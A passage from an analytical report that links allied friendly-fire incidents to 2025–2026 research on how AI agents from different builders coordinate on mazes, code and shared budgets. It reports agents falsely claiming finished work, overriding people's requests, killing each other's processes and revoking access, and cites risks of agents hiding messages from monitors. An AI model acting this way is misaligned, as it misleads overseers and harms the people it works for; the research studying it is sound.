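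Secrecy is not the established main cause of any of the six cases, but the sample is badly suited to testing whether allies can safely withhold more from each other than they fear. Four of the cases were between Americans, who had fewer secrets to keep from each other. The least is known about what each side had disclosed in the two cases with foreign partners. Governments are also more likely to publish an account of poor training than one of a secret flight or a withheld code, so secrecy could be a common cause that rarely appears in the public evidence.

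The Gettysburg shootdown supports the narrower conclusion that permission to share information is not enough. The two sides had full permission, years of common equipment and a strong wish to protect each other, yet the identity of the returning jets did not reach the people deciding to fire. Allies also need working links, a way to detect when those links fail, and enough practice to notice when an expected message has not come. The Army and the Air Force had the same problem over Iraq in 1994, although their equipment mostly worked then.

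In the four cases with a reasonably clear cause, the fact that could have helped was small:

| Incident | A fact that might have prevented it | How long it would help an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Hessen | "One of our drones is in this area tonight" | Hours |
| Gettysburg | "Three of our jets are still in the air" | Minutes |
| Drone boats | "This boat has stopped" | Minutes |
| Border drone | "The drone at this position is ours" | Minutes |

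None of these messages would disclose a sensor's weaknesses, a target-recognition model or the purpose of a flight. By contrast, telling every pilot that the cruiser's IFF was unreliable would have risked leaking a weakness that an enemy could exploit until the Navy fixed the software. But the pilots could have used the warning to protect themselves, for example by announcing themselves by radio before they approached. The Navy would have had to weigh that protection against the risk of a leak, as the Army should have done with the false missile tracks its Patriot crews saw before the 2003 invasion.

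## AI agents from different builders working together, 2025–2026

A single message to the right person might have saved the jets near the Gettysburg or the drone on the Texas border. AI agents built on language models can write such messages themselves, and agents from different companies can talk in ordinary English without an agreed message format. Since late 2025, researchers have tested how well these agents work together on mazes, software projects and shared budgets. The tests involve no weapons or enemy, but their subjects are AI systems rather than human crews.

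### A maze that neither agent can see whole

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. Two agents each get a copy of the map with about half the cells hidden by question marks, and the two copies together show the whole maze. The agents take turns writing messages, with a limit of 50 turns, and a move counts only if both agree to it. Nobody tells them how to name a cell or who should lead, so the task tests ad hoc teamwork in plain language.

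A pair scores 1 for reaching the goal and partial credit for getting closer to it. If the shortest route has eight steps and the agents stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75.

The researchers also tested each model alone, first with the full map and then with the two half-maps. The second test separates the difficulty of combining the maps from the difficulty of working with a partner. Half of the models solved nearly every maze with the full map. About a third did worse with the two halves, and almost all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than alone. Small models trained to imitate larger ones lost the most. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.99 with its copy, while its smallest version, GPT-5-nano, scored 0.38.

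In one failed run, two copies of Grok 3 misread each other's coordinates because one gave the row first and the other assumed the column came first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the opening messages did not reveal the mismatch.

### Are different models worse partners than copies?

Davidson and colleagues also paired everyday models from four builders. The table gives each pair's average score. The model in the left-hand column wrote the first message.

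| First to write | With Grok 3 mini | With Gemini 2.5 Flash | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini (xAI) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The four pairs of copies averaged 0.67 and the 12 mixed pairs averaged 0.74. Mixed pairs also completely solved 58% of mazes, against 48% for copies. Most of this advantage came from Claude Sonnet 4, whose copies sometimes explored separately, which the grading software could not follow. Without that model, the averages were 0.74 for copies and 0.75 for mixed pairs. Among these four models, a partner from another builder was about as good as a copy.

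Two weaker models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, may be an exception. They scored 0.39 and 0.36 when paired with copies of themselves, but 0.28 or 0.32 when paired with each other, depending on which went first. The evidence is mixed, however, because they completed slightly more mazes together than with copies.

Which model wrote first often mattered more. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3, the stronger model, went first and 0.62 when it went second. The second agent tended to copy the first one's style. When GPT-4.1 mini opened with a vague message, o3 planned only a few steps ahead instead of setting out the whole map.

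The researchers used this effect to help weak models. They had o3 write the opening message, which set out a coordinate system, then replaced it with the weak model. This one message improved the results substantially, although o3 had seen only its own half of the map. Bringing o3 in later helped less, and the benefit shrank as the weak models' conversation grew longer. In peacetime, allies could write a similar opening message that fixes how their agents name places and times without disclosing any positions.

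Identical models disagreed less often than different ones, but this is not always an advantage, because a copy might share its partner's error and not correct it. In one mixed pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly rejected a move, then accepted the correction after Grok 3 mini restated the map and asked it to check again.

The paired models came from separate builders, but both agents were given the same rules, map symbols and aim, in the same words. Allied systems would also differ in their sensors, instructions and surrounding software, and any of these differences could cause further misunderstandings that the maze does not test.

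### Two programmers on one project

Software projects are closer to real work because two changes can each be correct and still fail together. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks in 12 open-source code libraries. Each of two agents must add one feature and sees only its own instructions. The agents work on separate copies of the code and can message each other at any time. A program then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Programmers had already written a joint solution for each set of features, so the two features can always coexist.

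For comparison, the researchers gave both features to a single agent. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of solved tasks.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

Across all five models, success fell from 32% to 17%, a relative drop of 46%. The paper reports the drop as 30%, 41% or about 50% in different places. The 41% figure weights each difficulty level equally.

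Both agents in each of these pairs ran on the same model, so the fall comes from dividing the work and the instructions between them. It would occur even if every ally bought the same AI. The benchmark could also pair GPT-5 with Claude, but the paper gives no scores for mixed pairs.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why they failed. In 42%, an agent held a wrong belief about its partner. Typically, the partner had clearly described its work, but the agent carried on as if that work did not exist. Broken commitments caused 32%. For example, one agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported the job done, but the merged code had no such check. Poor messages caused the remaining 26%. In one case, an agent asked which approach the other preferred and never got an answer. With only 50 runs, the true share of failures caused by wrong beliefs could be anywhere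 from about 29% to 56%, so wrong beliefs may not be the most common cause.

CooperBench suggests that training may contribute to the agents' wrong beliefs. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they cannot check, because users may try to mislead them. In the benchmark, an agent cannot see its partner's copy of the code, so it has to rely on what the partner tells it. The paper does not test this explanation. If it is right, making agents more trusting would be risky for allies, because an enemy can also send messages posing as an ally.

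Success fell further as teams grew, from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four on a subset of 46 tasks. If each extra agent added a feature, some of this drop would be expected because more parts had to work. If features failed independently, the two-agent rate would imply success rates of about 57% for three features and 47% for four. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

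Dividing work among agents can help or hurt. Google and MIT researchers ran 180 experiments with several kinds of team and found effects ranging from an 81% gain to a 70% loss, depending on the task, according to The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds*.

### Do more messages help?

Khatua and colleagues repeated their experiment with messages switched off. GPT-5 solved 28% of the tasks either way. The average for all five models was 17.6% with no messages and 17.1% with them, although some agents used a fifth of their steps for messaging. If the runs were independent, these figures are consistent with messages raising the average by at most about one percentage point.

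The messages reduced the number of overlapping edits, and with an ordinary merge GPT-5's success rate rose from 14% to 20%. But this advantage disappeared once the researchers ran software that repairs overlaps.

One pair of agents that both had to change the same function exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. They agreed on where to work without agreeing on what the code should do. One agent reported that a setting would be on by default when it should have been off, and its partner did not notice.

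Allies often need to agree only on where each system will operate, as when they give each drone its own block of airspace. For this, CooperBench's drop in overlapping edits is more relevant than its unchanged success rate. Allies that run a joint strike or merge their track databases must also agree on what the information they share means, and for them the unchanged success rate is a reason for concern.

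The timing and content of messages seem to matter more than their number. Agents that stated a plan in their first message had conflicting edits in 29% of tasks, compared with 52% for the others. The difference held in seven of eight difficulty bands. This is a correlation, and agents that plan early may also be better at the rest of the job. The maze experiment is stronger evidence that a good opening helps, because the researchers chose which agent wrote it.

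Results from November 2026 with newer models support the same conclusion. Srinivasan and colleagues gave their nine-agent teams a group chat in some runs and had agents review each other's work in others, but neither reliably made the teams as safe as a single agent. The most reliable remedy was to give every agent a written safety specification and give one agent the authority to fix any part of the system. Allies could share the specification, but few would let a foreign agent rewrite their software.

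In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four settings where several people share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents stalled as teams grew, and some overrode other people's requests. Naming a leader and clearly stating priorities helped with the budget. Blocking agents from placing food orders until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than simply running them again.

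That block only makes an agent read the messages it has already received before it does something irreversible, so it adds no messages. An air-defence system could run the same check on its queued messages in milliseconds.

### Copies that make the same choice

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-term peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The separately built systems of allied actors are peers of this kind.

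In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the team, using the model Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws and produced about 27 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models write. Agents working separately found 21 flaws and produced 6.5 million tokens. The team had searched more of the code, and in the directories that both groups covered, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the two methods complemented each other. Searching is an easy task for a team because one agent's find rarely interferes with another's.

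Groups of agents chose the best option at most about 85% of the time when each agent held only part of the information needed for the decision. A single agent with all the information chose it more often.

Agents built on the same model also behave alike. 冷眸 reports that many of them make the same key decision, which causes congestion when they compete for the same thing. For example, copies of one model may all head for the same exit, whereas people in a crowd differ enough to spread out.

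Whether this is harmful depends on whether the agents need to match or to differ. Copies have an advantage in the lever game, where both players must pick the same lever. But suppose that two allied planners each choose one of ten quiet patrol areas without consulting each other. If they choose at random, they pick the same area 10% of the time. If both run on one model that picks the same favourite area 90% of the time, they meet in

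0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of cases, plus a tiny share in which both pick the same other area. A simple convention, such as "odd-numbered areas are yours", would prevent this without either ally revealing its choice.

Buying models from different builders reduces the similarity between them but does not remove it. *Scaling sameness*, an article from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, cites a study of more than 350 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree 33% of the time. The similarity was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which allies are most likely to buy.

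This weakens the argument, in the debate over common platforms, that separate models provide independent checks. But the 60% figure cannot be applied directly to air defence, because two wrong answers always agree when the only labels are "friend" and "hostile". Allies would need to know how often both models are wrong about the same aircraft, which they could measure by running both on the same recorded tracks and exchanging only the labels.

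Mixing models from one company can also help. According to NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, eight-agent teams that combined OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone. GPT-4o relied more on its own observations, while GPT-5.4 considered more alternative explanations.

新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！Anthropic：一个AI安全，一群AI未必* (2026) describes another Anthropic experiment, in which three agents on the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Only one version could end up in use, and at first no agent knew that the others existed. When its work disappeared, each agent concluded that someone was sabotaging it. The agents killed each other's processes and removed each other's access rights. With the model Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, after which the agents cleaned up, apologised and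 asked a human to step in.

The three tasks were incompatible, so this was conflict rather than miscoordination. But an agent can mistake unexplained interference for an attack even when everyone wants the same outcome, as the F-16 pilot did with the Patriot radar in 2003. Telling the agents that others were working on the same program would have corrected the false belief, but they would still have had to settle whose version to use.

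### What agent protocols carry

Companies already have standard ways to connect agents. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), from 2024, links an agent to tools. A program lists the tools it offers, the agent calls one with the necessary details, and the program returns a result. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), from 2025, links agents to each other. An agent publishes a description of what it can do, another agent sends it a task, and the first agent returns messages, progress reports and finished files. The sender does not need to know the other agent's model or instructions, which suits allies well.

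Neither protocol creates a shared state. Suppose B's agent sends A's agent the drone's new route over A2A, and A's agent reports the task as completed. B still does not know whether A's battery has the route, or whether an older route has since arrived from another source and replaced it. The owners have to agree separately on what a "route" includes, when it expires and which of two conflicting versions counts.

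Davidson and colleagues doubt that fixed protocols can solve the problem, because nobody can define a format in advance for every situation or force all owners to use it. They note that researchers designed standard languages for agents in the 1990s, but a 1998 review still found that agents from different vendors "cannot communicate with each other". Language models have largely removed that obstacle, but the two Grok 3 agents still misunderstood each other despite communicating fluently.

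Allies could combine the two approaches. Their agents could talk freely but put anything that affects safety into a structured handoff, a message with fixed fields. The failures in these experiments suggest some of the fields.

| Field | Example | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | "Row first, counted from the top left" | Two agents read coordinates in opposite orders |
| Exact content | "This setting is off by default" | Agents agreed where to edit but not on the value |
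| Evidence | The changed lines of code | An agent reported work that was not there |
| Version and expiry | "Route 7, valid until 14:20" | An old plan stays in use |
| Required reply | "Repeat the route number" | A question goes unanswered |

Khatua and colleagues recommend some of these measures, such as pasting in the code that an agent has promised, but they did not test whether the measures help agents succeed more often. Allies would find the evidence field hardest to fill, because proof that a radar has updated its database may reveal how the radar works.

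A signed record of actions is one form of evidence. In a simulated town built by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the record proved 92% of the complaints that victims filed, while witnesses' reports alone proved 42%. Signing alone did not reduce harmful behaviour, which changed only when a rule or penalty used the record. A signature also proves only who sent a report, not that it is correct.

### Who can fix a failure between organisations?

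Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, offer a framework for agents that meet across organisational boundaries. Gradient Institute prepared it for the Australian government. It sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents have:

- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations follow agreed rules, but none can change another's agents.
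- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

For each tier, the framework separates failures in how agents interact from failures in how organisations govern them, and identifies who can act. It attributes new failures in the federated tier to misaligned incentives, and predicts failures in the open tier that spread across whole populations of agents. The dangers it lists include agents that hide messages from their monitors, messages that people can no longer understand, and events too fast for human oversight. With each successive tier, an owner can apply fewer of the controls alone and depends more on shared rules and public infrastructure.

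NATO would belong in the federated tier. A coalition formed in a few weeks might start closer to the open tier, with agents that interact before their owners have agreed on any rules. The framework's advice to decide before deployment who can switch off, correct or investigate each agent is useful for such a coalition.

Its emphasis on incentives fits competing companies better than allied air defences. The Gettysburg and the jets it fired at belonged to the same navy, which would put them in the safest tier, and the agents in CooperBench had no reason to work against each other. In both cases, the ship or agent that acted either did not receive the relevant information or was not influenced by it. The tier is therefore more useful for identifying who can repair a fault than for predicting how likely the fault is.

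### When the partner may not reveal its instructions

None of these experiments tests the situation that matters most to allies, in which agents from different builders share a goal but have orders to keep some facts from each other. The maze agents could describe their whole map, and pairs that did so early tended to score higher. The programming agents could quote their instructions in full.

The results suggest that secrecy may do little harm when agents only have to keep out of each other's way. The opening message from o3 helped partly because it fixed a coordinate system, which is not secret, and an agent can reserve lines 1161 to 1230 of a file without explaining what it will write there. Secrecy would probably do much more harm when agents are building one thing together, because the wrong default value in CooperBench was the kind of detail a secretive partner would leave out.

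Researchers could test this by running the CooperBench tasks with different limits on what agents may disclose. One group could communicate freely, a second could name only the lines it will edit, and a third could say only whether two plans conflict. But in the 2026 results, agents that communicated freely finished no more projects than agents that didn't communicate, so researchers could not measure the harm from secrecy by counting finished projects alone. They would have to count overlapping edits as well, or use models that benefit from communicating.

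Tests would also need to include pairs of different models, since a model may guess a copy's hidden instructions more easily than a different model's. Replacing one agent with an updated version halfway through would simulate an ally changing its software without notice. Tests of pairs may not predict how a larger coalition behaves. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) found that interaction between models can magnify or even reverse the preferences each has alone, and that the effect does not grow in proportion to group size.
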